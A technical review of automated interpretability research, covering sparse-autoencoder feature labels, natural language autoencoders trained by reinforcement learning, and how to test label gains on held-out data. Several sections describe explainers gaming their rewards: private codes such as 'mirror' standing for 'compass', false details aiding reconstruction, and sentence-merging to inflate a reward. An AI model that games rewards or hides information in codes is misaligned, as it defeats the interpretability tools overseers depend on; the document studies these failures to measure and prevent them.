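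Li and colleagues examined how much of the disagreement between the explainer's explanations and Neuronpedia's labels came from explainer errors. A person reviewed 100 explanations that a judge had rated completely unlike the Neuronpedia label. Poor original labels accounted for 43.5% of the cases and clear explainer errors for 27%. The rest came from judge errors and features with too few activations. In one case, Neuronpedia's label mentioned computational processes, but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", which the explainer correctly described as comparisons and contrasts.

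An explainer trained by imitation can therefore write better labels than the ones it learned from. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie et al., 2026) compares this to regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points behind it. Errors that vary from label to label tend to average out over thousands of examples, but the explainer learns errors that recur across a whole class of features.

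The paper's own method left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which rescales and shifts the feature's direction before it enters the model. The simplest version has one more parameter than the direction has entries. On Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% of the texts written from the best adapter's labels activated the feature at all, compared with 50.0% of those written from the training labels.

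Part of that gap comes from selection. For every method, Pepper and colleagues generated six candidates per feature and chose among them, but the six candidates for the training label were identical copies. When they used the original label and five paraphrases instead, the training labels' figure rose to 60.4%. The adapter's advantage over labels chosen this way is therefore about 9 points. The adapter also had a higher detection F1, at 0.747 against 0.701.

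On Llama-3.1-8B, the best adapter again beat the paraphrases on generated texts, 47.6% to 41.1%, but here the highest detection score of any adapter only equalled the original labels' 0.722. An explainer that never trained on a generation score can therefore improve on generated texts without improving on real ones. The same pattern in a reward-trained explainer would not, by itself, prove that the reward had distorted its labels.

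It is also unclear from these results what DPO adds to imitation followed by selection. In SAEExplainer's ablation, the model trained only by imitation wrote one label per feature, and its labels scored slightly below those it was trained to imitate. A fairer comparison with the DPO-trained explainer would let the imitation-only model write six labels per feature and keep the one with the highest activation. This selection would require 24 generated texts for every new feature, whereas the DPO-trained explainer needs none.

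## Reinforcement learning against a reconstructor

SAEExplainer learned from two rounds of comparisons, and a fixed procedure scored its labels. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which researchers at Anthropic published in May 2026, are optimized much more heavily. Reinforcement learning rewards an explainer over hundreds of updates for writing texts from which a second model can rebuild an activation vector. The second model learns at the same time, so the scorer changes along with the explainer.

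An NLA explains one vector at one token, not what a feature responds to in general. The results are still relevant to feature explanations because NLA training also uses a score as a proxy for accuracy and optimizes that score for a long time.

### The loss and the two updates

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy becomes the explainer, which they call the activation verbalizer. A program puts the activation h in place of a special token in the explainer's prompt, and the explainer writes a text z of four or five short passages. The other copy, cut off after the layer that h came from, becomes the reconstructor. It reads only z and produces an estimate R(z) of the original vector. Both models train to reduce the same loss, averaged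 over activations and texts:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

With h̄ as the mean activation, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression from z to h. The explainer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of discrete words, and the error can't be backpropagated through them. Each text z receives the reward r = −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes texts with high rewards more likely.

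For open models, the Anthropic team uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several texts for the same activation and compares them with one another. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, arrived independently at nearly the same method and trained it on the model Qwen3-8B. Chalnev samples four texts per activation and weights each one by

A = (r − r̄) / s,

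where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If the four reconstructions have cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74 with the original, the weights are 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. They would be the same if the gaps were ten times smaller. Training therefore keeps pushing when the candidates are almost equally good, much as SAEExplainer's training does.

The program computes this reward by measuring the distance itself, so no wording can make a distant vector score as a close one. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable to a human, or even related in meaning to the activation. The main danger, in the terms of the sum at the start, is therefore mismatch.

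### The warm start and the KL penalty

In early experiments that began with plain copies of the model, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE rose. The explainer had not been trained on inputs where a late-layer activation took the place of a word, so it wrote nonsense at first, and the reward did not push it back toward English.

The team solved this with a warm start, which is supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They cut text snippets at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read each snippet, without seeing the activation, and guessed the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The explainer learned to write these lists of guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement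 learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A second safeguard is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it compares the explainer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. Let V be the current explainer and V₀ the warm-started one. Training then maximizes

E[r(h, z)] − β · KL(V ‖ V₀),

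where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reconstructor stood still, the best explainer under this objective would write each text with a probability proportional to

V₀(z|h) · exp(r(h, z)/β).

Suppose V₀ writes some odd text 100 times less often than an accurate description. The odd text becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is more than 4.6β higher, since ln 100 is about 4.6. The penalty discourages garbled text, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A wrong name in a fluent sentence may be almost as probable under V₀ as the right one, so the penalty would barely discourage it.

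The choice of V₀ also affects the style of the output. Chalnev applies the penalty against the original model without any activation, which keeps the output close to ordinary text. The Anthropic version keeps it close to the warm start's descriptions, and the output retains their short paragraphs and bold headings throughout training.

### Private codes

The explainer can exploit a fixed reconstructor only through the reconstructor's existing errors. It may find strange phrases that happen to produce the right vector, but the reconstructor won't learn any new ones. A reconstructor that trains alongside the explainer can adapt to the explainer's habits, including bad ones. Suppose the explainer writes "mirror" slightly more often when the character in a story is carrying a compass. The reconstructor learns to associate "mirror" with a compass, which raises the reward for "mirror", so the explainer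 writes it more often. "Mirror" becomes a private code for "compass" between the two models, and the reward does not discourage it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that this can happen under standard training. Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from a template with five slots, such as a name, a place and an object, so that the correct content of every explanation was known. In all five runs, the NLA developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. For one story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.10 or 0.11, respectively, while replacing the correct name lowered it by only 0.01.

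The same explanation stated that Mia goes on to paint. The vector could not have contained this, because the story had not yet reached her next activity at that token. Replacing "paint" still lowered the reconstruction score by 0.14, because the explainer had no activity to report and had used the word to send other information.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this explainer's output. The share of claims in the coded slots that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, whereas a reconstructor that was simply worse would have lost its dependence on both kinds of claim.

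The usual test for NLAs of full-sized models is to rewrite the explanation and measure how much FVE remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Dingeto ran a similar test on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, using a reconstruction score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

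| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| All words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

Shuffling single words destroys the grammar, so the large loss in that row doesn't contradict the small loss from shuffling whole bullet points. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model rewrite the explanations from a released NLA. Rewriting them moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different activation.

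These results make a code in the exact wording unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about codes of the kind Dingeto found. A good paraphrase or French translation of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror, so a code in which the reconstructor reads "mirror" as "compass" passes the test. Detecting such a code requires an independent reconstructor or a check of the claims themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the gains don't come mainly from such codes. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) kept one reconstructor frozen during a training run on Qwen2.5-7B with a modified reward. With this reconstructor, explanations scored 0.332 at the warm start and 0.466 after 200 updates, so they became more informative even to a reconstructor that had not adapted to them. But the reconstructor trained alongside the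 explainer improved nearly seven times as much on the new explanations as on the old ones, so it was clearly adapting to the explainer's changing language.

### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew in advance what an explanation should reveal. In each test, a model reads the explanation and tries, for example, to classify the original passage. Results improved as FVE rose for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. That NLA came first on four of the five tests even though it had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs of different models.

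Lek and colleagues found a clearer improvement when they retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. They paired similar passages that give different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probable the right answer became when a judge read the passage's own explanation instead of its partner's. This log ratio rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 at the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. An explanation that conveyed only the topic would score about 0.

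Most of that rise, however, comes from the partner's explanation becoming more misleading. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49, while the harm from the wrong one grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. Training made the explanations more specific, and a specific explanation misleads more when it belongs to another passage.

The texts can also help with real investigations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation to change a planned rhyme on "rabbit" to one on "mouse", and used the reconstructor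 to turn the edit into a change in Opus 4.6's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

Both results show that the explanations contain real information, but not how much of it comes from reinforcement learning, because neither compares the final explainer with the warm-started one. The team did compare explainers from several stages of training by fine-tuning them to answer questions about activations, and the warm-started explainer sometimes did better than the later ones.

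Writing quality fell steadily. The reward's use of a logarithm of the error may have contributed, because it meant that halving a small error raised the reward as much as halving a large one. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was much better at the same FVE.

### Whether false claims become more common

Many specific claims in the explanations are false. In Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Its explanation for a passage on Korean history included a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had reason to expect it to fall, since deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false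 one.

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code found a worse result. The researchers trained a second NLA whose warm start used descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
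| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reached almost the same final FVE as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A researcher who saw only the two FVE figures would have no reason to prefer either NLA.

The rise in FVE from 0.61 to 0.70 probably understates how much reconstruction improved. The first figure seems to measure reconstruction from Claude's own descriptions, while the second measures the full round trip through the explainer. In a later run with normal descriptions, the round-trip FVE was only 0.35 after the warm start. If the first run started from a similar score, FVE doubled while the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

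Reinforcement learning removed text that carried no information. In another variant, every description in the warm start ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The explainer dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 updates, presumably because it took up part of a 150-token limit. False claims survived all 780 updates, which suggests that they helped the reconstructor.

Model size is one possible reason why the rate of false claims stayed flat at Anthropic but rose here. When Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, the text did not support 92.6% of claims for the 7-billion-parameter model, 83.1% for the 12-billion one, and about 76% for those with 27 and 70 billion. Size seems to affect the level of false claims, at least up to a point. But these figures come from finished NLAs, so they can't show whether size also affects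 how the rate changes during training.

The replication also used only 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's configuration. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because Lek and colleagues reached an FVE of about 0.75, close to that of the released NLAs, and the share of unsupported claims still rose by up to 11 percentage points.

The judge in the replication is a more serious concern. It gave nonsensical claims a score of zero, so worse writing would have lowered the plausibility score even if the intelligible claims had stayed equally accurate. This rule probably explains some, but not all, of the fall from 21% to 7.6%. To explain all of it, about 64% of the claims would have had to become nonsense, and the published examples are clumsy but mostly intelligible. One describes a passage about strength training as "exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing".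 Lek and colleagues graded writing separately from truth, although their judge may also have counted malformed claims as unsupported.

The evidence for a rise is therefore fairly good for small open models. For Claude models, the only evidence is Anthropic's own measurement, which used a different judge and covered only verifiable claims. None of these measurements shows that the standard reward makes explanations more truthful in NLAs with a normal warm start. In the NLA with the false start, the share of plausible claims did rise, but only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

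### How a false detail can help

Explanations from the NLA with the false start usually got the last word of the text right. Claude tended to quote it correctly even when told to write falsehoods. The final paragraph, which describes the last token, also matters far more for reconstruction than the others. An NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words can therefore earn most of the reward even if the rest of the explanation is wrong.

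But the false claims contribute to the reconstruction score. In an experiment on the larger model Qwen 3.6-27B, reinforcement learning had raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, yet about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the text. The researcher then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. Replacing the specific details with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and styles but keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072. The difference was larger on Anthropic's released NLAs, where the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

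This result can be reconciled with Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen2.5-7B explainer if the details convey the gist. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, found that only about 2% of them clearly affected the reconstruction, and concluded that the score depends on the gist. In one sample from the Qwen 3.6-27B experiment, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and Redmond became Austin, which also changed the apparent subject from maps to payments. The remaining names still indicate the subject when only one is changed, but not when all are changed at once. Dingeto warns that his test has low sensitivity, so 2% is a lower bound.

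A wrong name can therefore work as shorthand for a topic. The reconstructor can infer the country, period and type of document from the few tokens in the name of a Korean chronicle, even if the passage never mentions that chronicle. A vague but true description would need more words to convey the same information.

Several wrong details can help reconstruction more than one. Lek and colleagues quote an explanation of a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, his last name as Scott Gellell, and his full name as Tracy Ellzell. None is right, but together they indicate to the reconstructor that the text is giving a person's real name, and perhaps something about how it sounds. This resembles a hedged label, except that no item has to be correct. It may also explain why FVE fell substantially when Fraser-Taliente and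 colleagues had a model remove contradictions from the explanations. They attribute the loss to missing information, which the contradictory claims may have carried.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A text can pick out the right vector from among many and still be wrong about what the vector represents. With Chalnev's explainer, 95.7% of 1,000 activations were the closest match to the vector rebuilt from their own description, but the descriptions often kept the structure of a passage and changed its contents. For example, a passage about Alice giving apples to Bob was described as one about Sarah giving away marbles.

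The descriptions also omit information that the activation vector contains. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a simple linear classifier recovered the first digit of the answer from the vector every time, but Chalnev's descriptions included it only 52% of the time.

Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor to test both whether explanations identify their activations and whether they are accurate. The correct explanation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a version of itself with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance, given the standard error of 6.7 points. A weakness of the accuracy test is that it treats the NLA's original explanation as true, when many claims in such explanations are false. Some of the changes may have replaced one falsehood with another, in which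 case there would be no reason for the original to score higher.

### Repaired rewards

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the form of the reward. Many activations may fit the same text, but the reconstructor has to make a single guess. If all vectors have length 1 and μ is the mean of the activations that fit the text, a guess u has an expected squared error of 2 − 2μ·u. The best guess points in the direction of μ and has an expected error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. The reward therefore depends only on the mean, so adding information that doesn't change the mean doesn't increase the reward.

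Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The text "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the text.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and bases the reward on how much the text helps remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies somewhere between right and up, the text "it is horizontal" is enough to show that the original points right. The table compares this reward with the standard one.

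| | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on classifying the passages stayed within a point of the standard method for all three models. Predicting whether the model would answer or refuse a request became slightly harder for two of them and easier for the third. Flow-NLA mostly prevents the growth in false claims during training but does little about those introduced by the warm start. More than 60% of claims remain unsupported, and the new reward still doesn't check them. Lek and colleagues caution that technical differences between their runs make it hard to attribute the results to the reward alone.

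A more direct approach is to reward the missing property, but the explainer can game that reward too. Dingeto rewarded the released Qwen explainer for sentences that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The explainer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

He had more success changing the model under study. While that model trained, he added small classifiers that had to read chosen facts from its activations. In the template stories, NLAs for models trained this way stated those facts correctly and developed no private codes. On Pythia-160M, 44% of the context words the explainer stated were correct, compared with 6% without the classifiers. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it can't explain a model that has finished training.

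In the Qwen 3.6-27B experiment, the researcher added an entity check to the reward. A program finds the names, numbers and similar details in an explanation, searches for each in the source text, and returns the share it finds. Over 800 further updates, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on texts outside the training set, while FVE stayed about the same (0.413 before and 0.419 after). Ten language models acting as judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. When they had compared explanations from before and after the original reinforcement learning, they preferred the later ones only 54.5% of the time, which is consistent with no preference.

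This result shows that false details aren't necessary for good reconstruction, but the check would be easy to game. If the explainer kept all its correct entities and deleted four fifths of the false ones, the share would rise from 0.124 to 0.417 without any new correct details. The stable FVE is some evidence that this didn't happen, since the reconstruction depended so heavily on the details. The explainer could also attach correct names to false statements. "Jake sued Maria" passes if both names occur in the text, even if the text says that Jake married her.

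Copying the input would satisfy both parts of the reward. Chalnev had already pointed out that an explainer could make reconstruction trivial by reproducing the prompt, because the reconstructor is a version of the same model and would reach nearly the same state. In a quick follow-up to the Qwen2.5-7B replication, the researcher trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. Given the exact tokens, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the NLA that wrote descriptions. Every name in a perfect copy would also pass the entity check.

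This hasn't happened so far because the explainer sees only one vector and can't recover the exact words from it. Its attempts at quotation gave an FVE of 0.19 after the warm start. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, but the quotations were still largely invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their explainers quote some sentences verbatim. They argue that full copying is impossible because explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and the texts are longer. But that limit offers less protection than it seems to, because 64 tokens were enough for an FVE of 0.81.

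The warm start also offers some protection. The released Qwen reconstructor, which had learned to decode descriptions, scored only 0.27 on Dingeto's scale when he gave it the raw text. A reconstructor that keeps training could learn to decode copied text as the explainer gets better at producing it, so freezing the reconstructor would reduce the reward for copying.

The entity check also penalizes some of the most useful things an NLA can report. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages and before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. This led Anthropic to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. A program that searched the prompt for the word "Russian" would have marked those explanations as wrong.

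## Checking the gain on held-out contexts

Rescoring an optimized explanation on held-out contexts removes the advantage it had on the contexts used to optimize it, but only if neither the explainer nor the person tuning it has had any information about the held-out contexts.

### Splitting by document

The researcher first assigns whole documents at random to a writing set, a choosing set and a final test set. The explainer reads excerpts from the writing set. The choosing set supplies the scores for picking among candidates, or the counterexamples for revising them. The researcher doesn't use the test set until each feature has one new explanation, then scores that explanation and the one it would replace on the same test contexts. The difference between the two scores is the held-out gain.

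Splitting by excerpt would put parts of one document in several sets. Suppose a feature responds to court rulings, and excerpts from a long article about one trial end up in all three sets. A label that names the defendant would do well on the test excerpts from that article but fail on excerpts about any other trial.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by taking its explaining and testing excerpts from different articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. A feature must fire about once per 10,000 tokens to supply 50 activating test excerpts, so rarer features are tested on fewer. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched 2 million tokens and dropped every feature with fewer than 15 activating excerpts. They also dropped features when more than a tenth of their excerpts no longer activated them after being shortened.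 Together, the two rules removed 51% of the features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. A gain measured after such filtering may not hold for the removed features.

Shortening a context can remove the words a feature depends on, so the researcher has to measure activations on the exact text the scorer will read. Even a difference that isn't visible in the text can change the activations. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 snippets without the special token that marks the beginning of a text, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was included.

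### Activations of every strength

If all the positive test examples are strong activations, a label can become too narrow without its score falling. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore divides the nonzero activations into quartiles by strength and tests on up to 50 examples from across the quartiles. The quartile boundaries come from the articles used to write the explanations, so the test articles don't affect them.

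Suppose a label accepts 95%, 80%, 50% and 35% of the contexts in the four quartiles, from strongest to weakest, for an overall recall of 65%. A revision that accepts all of the strongest quartile but only 20% of the weakest, with the middle two unchanged, would gain 5 percentage points of recall on a test of the strongest quartile alone and lose 2.5 points on a test of all four. Reporting each quartile separately lets readers who consider the weakest activations noise set that quartile aside.

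### Close negatives

The test set also needs both random and close negatives. Ma and colleagues argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. To expose overly broad explanations, they use a similarity search to find close negatives, which they report are more effective at refuting wrong explanations.

A similarity search usually turns each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. It then ranks the corpus by closeness to an activating sentence and keeps the nearest sentences on which the feature's measured activation is zero. For "don't stop the car", it might return "don't start the car". That sentence tests whether the label requires the word "stop", but not whether it excludes "the bus stop", which may rank far down the list because its meaning is different. A search for inactive excerpts containing "stop" would find it.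 Texts on which a similar feature fires, the kind that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses, may reveal other errors. Mixing several kinds of search is best, and none of them should depend on the label.

Ma and colleagues write each explanation as a set of components, so that it can cover several meanings, and refine it with a tree-based method. Each explanation can branch into several revisions, and each of those into more, so a bad revision doesn't spoil the rest. They report that both the format and the tree improve the explanations, and that testing on close negatives exposes biases in existing methods. The last result fits the earlier example, in which a hedged label beat a narrow one on random negatives but lost on close ones. But if a reviser has already worked with close negatives from one kind of search, an improvement on negatives from a different kind would be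 stronger evidence, because the revisions may be tuned to the first.

A tree of revisions also quickly increases the number of labels scored on the choosing set. If every label gets three revisions, four rounds starting from one label produce 120 new labels, and the best score among them has the same upward bias as in best-of-n sampling.

Even a perfect label may not score 1 on the closest negatives, because some features fail to activate on texts that fit them. Tian and colleagues had a model write texts similar to a feature's activating examples, without using a label, and then showed people 62 that did not activate the feature. The raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating texts. A search for the most similar inactive sentences will find many such texts. Scores on close negatives are therefore more useful for comparing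 two labels than for judging one label against a perfect score.

### Leaks between the sets

Splitting by document doesn't help if the same text appears in several documents, as news agency reports, licences and website boilerplate often do. The researcher should remove these copies before splitting, for example by searching for long runs of identical tokens. Short matches are harder to judge. Tian and colleagues found that 3.7% of pairs of activating excerpts for the same feature shared at least five tokens ending at the activating one. Some of those pairs may be copies, but if a feature responds to a fixed phrase, the shared tokens are what triggers it, and removing the matching excerpts would leave nothing to test the explanation on. It is reasonable to delete long matches and report the gain with and without the short ones.

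The strongest examples can also end up in more than one set when a pipeline draws each set from the same ranked list. Chen found a related leak in delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, which resets the random seed before each draw. As a result, 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also gone to the explainer. This overlap favours the explainer on every feature. For example, if a label covers 80% of new activating examples and all of the ones the explainer saw, its measured recall is 0.84 instead of 0.80.

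Pepper and colleagues select a label in one phase and rescore it in a second. Rescoring removes the boost a label gets from being selected for a chance high score only to the extent that the second phase uses new texts.

The final test also needs features that weren't used to choose the prompt. Suppose someone tries 30 equally good prompts on 100 features, and the prompts' mean scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best prompt will appear about 0.02 better than average, and fresh contexts for the same 100 features won't remove the part of this lead that comes from the choice of features. SAEs often contain several nearly identical features, which should all go on the same side of the split. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) made a similar split in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a study of interventions on SAE features. They used 7,063 prompts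 to choose candidate features and 1,755 others for every estimate.

### Answers hidden in the test items

The way a program builds a test item can reveal the answer. Chen examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, in which the scorer judges marked tokens, for 500 GPT-2 features. In 91.3% of the activating snippets, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and accepts any snippet whose middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that graded the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but if the marks on the negatives were placed randomly, the rule would still score 0.880, higher than the language models.

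The language models may not have used this shortcut. Only 16 items per scorer could have revealed it, and those showed no sign of it. Even if the models did use it, it would cancel out of the gain if it helped the old and new labels equally. It becomes a problem if an optimizer finds it. Predicting activation on the middle token alone gives an average correlation of 0.73 on these snippets, so "the middle word of the excerpt" could become a high-scoring label if the simulator can count.

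Cutting the excerpts at random positions removes this shortcut. Predicting the same position for every feature then scored at most 0.015. The commercial scorer Jev reached 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the explanations between features, so it was clearly using their content. The same shuffling test is easy to run on any scorer.

Top-and-random sampling leaves another shortcut, because a simulator can score well by recognizing which excerpts are active without locating the active tokens. Chen separates the two abilities by splitting the simulation score into two terms:

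ρ = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's mean, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpt means. The share of variance between excerpts is η² for the real activations and η̂² for the simulated ones. Predicting each excerpt's mean activation for all its tokens would score exactly η. For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160 on average. If an optimized explanation improves only the second term, it better predicts which excerpts are active, but not which tokens within them are active.

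### How many contexts

If a scorer using a label is right on 80% of contexts, the standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 0.04 with 100 contexts and 0.013 with 1,000. The standard error is larger when errors on contexts from the same document are correlated. With five contexts per document and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1.8 times as large, so 100 contexts give about the same precision as 56 independent ones.

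Only the contexts where the old and new labels give different results affect the gain. If the results differ on a fifth of contexts and the true gain is 0.04, the gain measured on 100 contexts has a standard error of 0.045. Detecting that gain for one feature with a probability of 80% takes about 1,000 contexts. In one of Chen's experiments, with ten excerpts per feature, the best of the existing explanations differed between two halves of the same set for 25% to 31% of features.

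Averaging over many features makes the mean score much more precise, but it doesn't reduce selection bias, which raises every feature's score. With 100 independent contexts for each of 1,000 features, the standard error of a mean accuracy of 80% is about 0.0013. If picking the luckiest candidate adds 0.06 to each score, it also adds 0.06 to the mean, nearly 50 times the standard error. A narrow confidence interval around the mean score on the contexts used to choose the explanations is therefore no evidence that the gain is real.

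A reliable mean doesn't show which individual labels improved, either. If none of the 1,000 labels were better and the researcher tested each at a 5% error rate, about 50 would still appear to be. Khera's method in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* limits the expected share of false discoveries. It remains valid when tests for different features depend on one another, which matters here because features often share test contexts. Khera applies it to experiments that switch features off, but researchers could also use it to compare labels.

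### Why a test set wears out

Suppose a researcher fixes k explanations in advance and scores them all on n independent contexts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε:

P(some error > ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

When k explanations are scored on n held-out contexts, all the errors are below √(ln(40k)/(2n)) with 95% confidence. For 1,000 contexts, this bound is 0.043 for one explanation and 0.064 for 100. It grows slowly with k, roughly as √(ln k / n).

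This bound fails when earlier scores influence later explanations. Suppose k rules randomly label each of 1,000 contexts as activating a feature or not, and half of the contexts activate it. Someone who sees the scores can reverse every rule that scored below 0.50 and take a majority vote of all the rules. The table gives the expected scores on the same contexts.

| Random rules scored | Best single rule | Vote |
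|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

On fresh contexts, every number in the table would be 0.50. Each score reveals a little about the test set, and the vote combines this information, so its false gain at first grows in proportion to √(k/n). A revision loop that keeps every wording that raised the score does something similar.

Real optimization loops probably overfit more slowly, since a short label that makes sense can't encode arbitrary facts about 1,000 contexts. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in submissions to a real competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, although a deliberate attack on the same kind of leaderboard worked well. An explainer trained with a reward is more like the attacker than like a person who makes occasional revisions.

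### Reusing a test set safely

A held-out test set loses reliability more slowly when the explainer learns less about each result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove this with a counting argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose an explainer submits ten labels in turn and learns only whether each one passed. If its random choices are held fixed, it can write at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different labels, whatever the test set contains. The bound for labels fixed in advance then applies with k = 1,023, which gives 0.073 on 1,000 contexts. If the explainer instead learns the exact number of correct answers each time, there are about 1,001⁹ possible labels, and the bound rises to 0.18.

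With Thresholdout, the reusable holdout from Dwork and colleagues, a researcher works freely on the choosing set and asks the program whether a score from it holds up on the test set. If the two scores are close, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the number of contexts, provided that the number of overfitted scores it has to correct grows no faster than the square of the number of contexts. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticizes this limit and proposes an alternative that can test a wider range of hypotheses. It is meant for researchers who develop hypotheses on one set by any method and confirm them on the other before publication.

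Blum and Hardt's Ladder method reveals a score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and then rounds it. With a margin of 0.02 and a current best of 0.78, the method reports 0.78 for a label that scores 0.79 and 0.82 for one that scores 0.813. Withholding small fluctuations prevents the explainer from learning from them.

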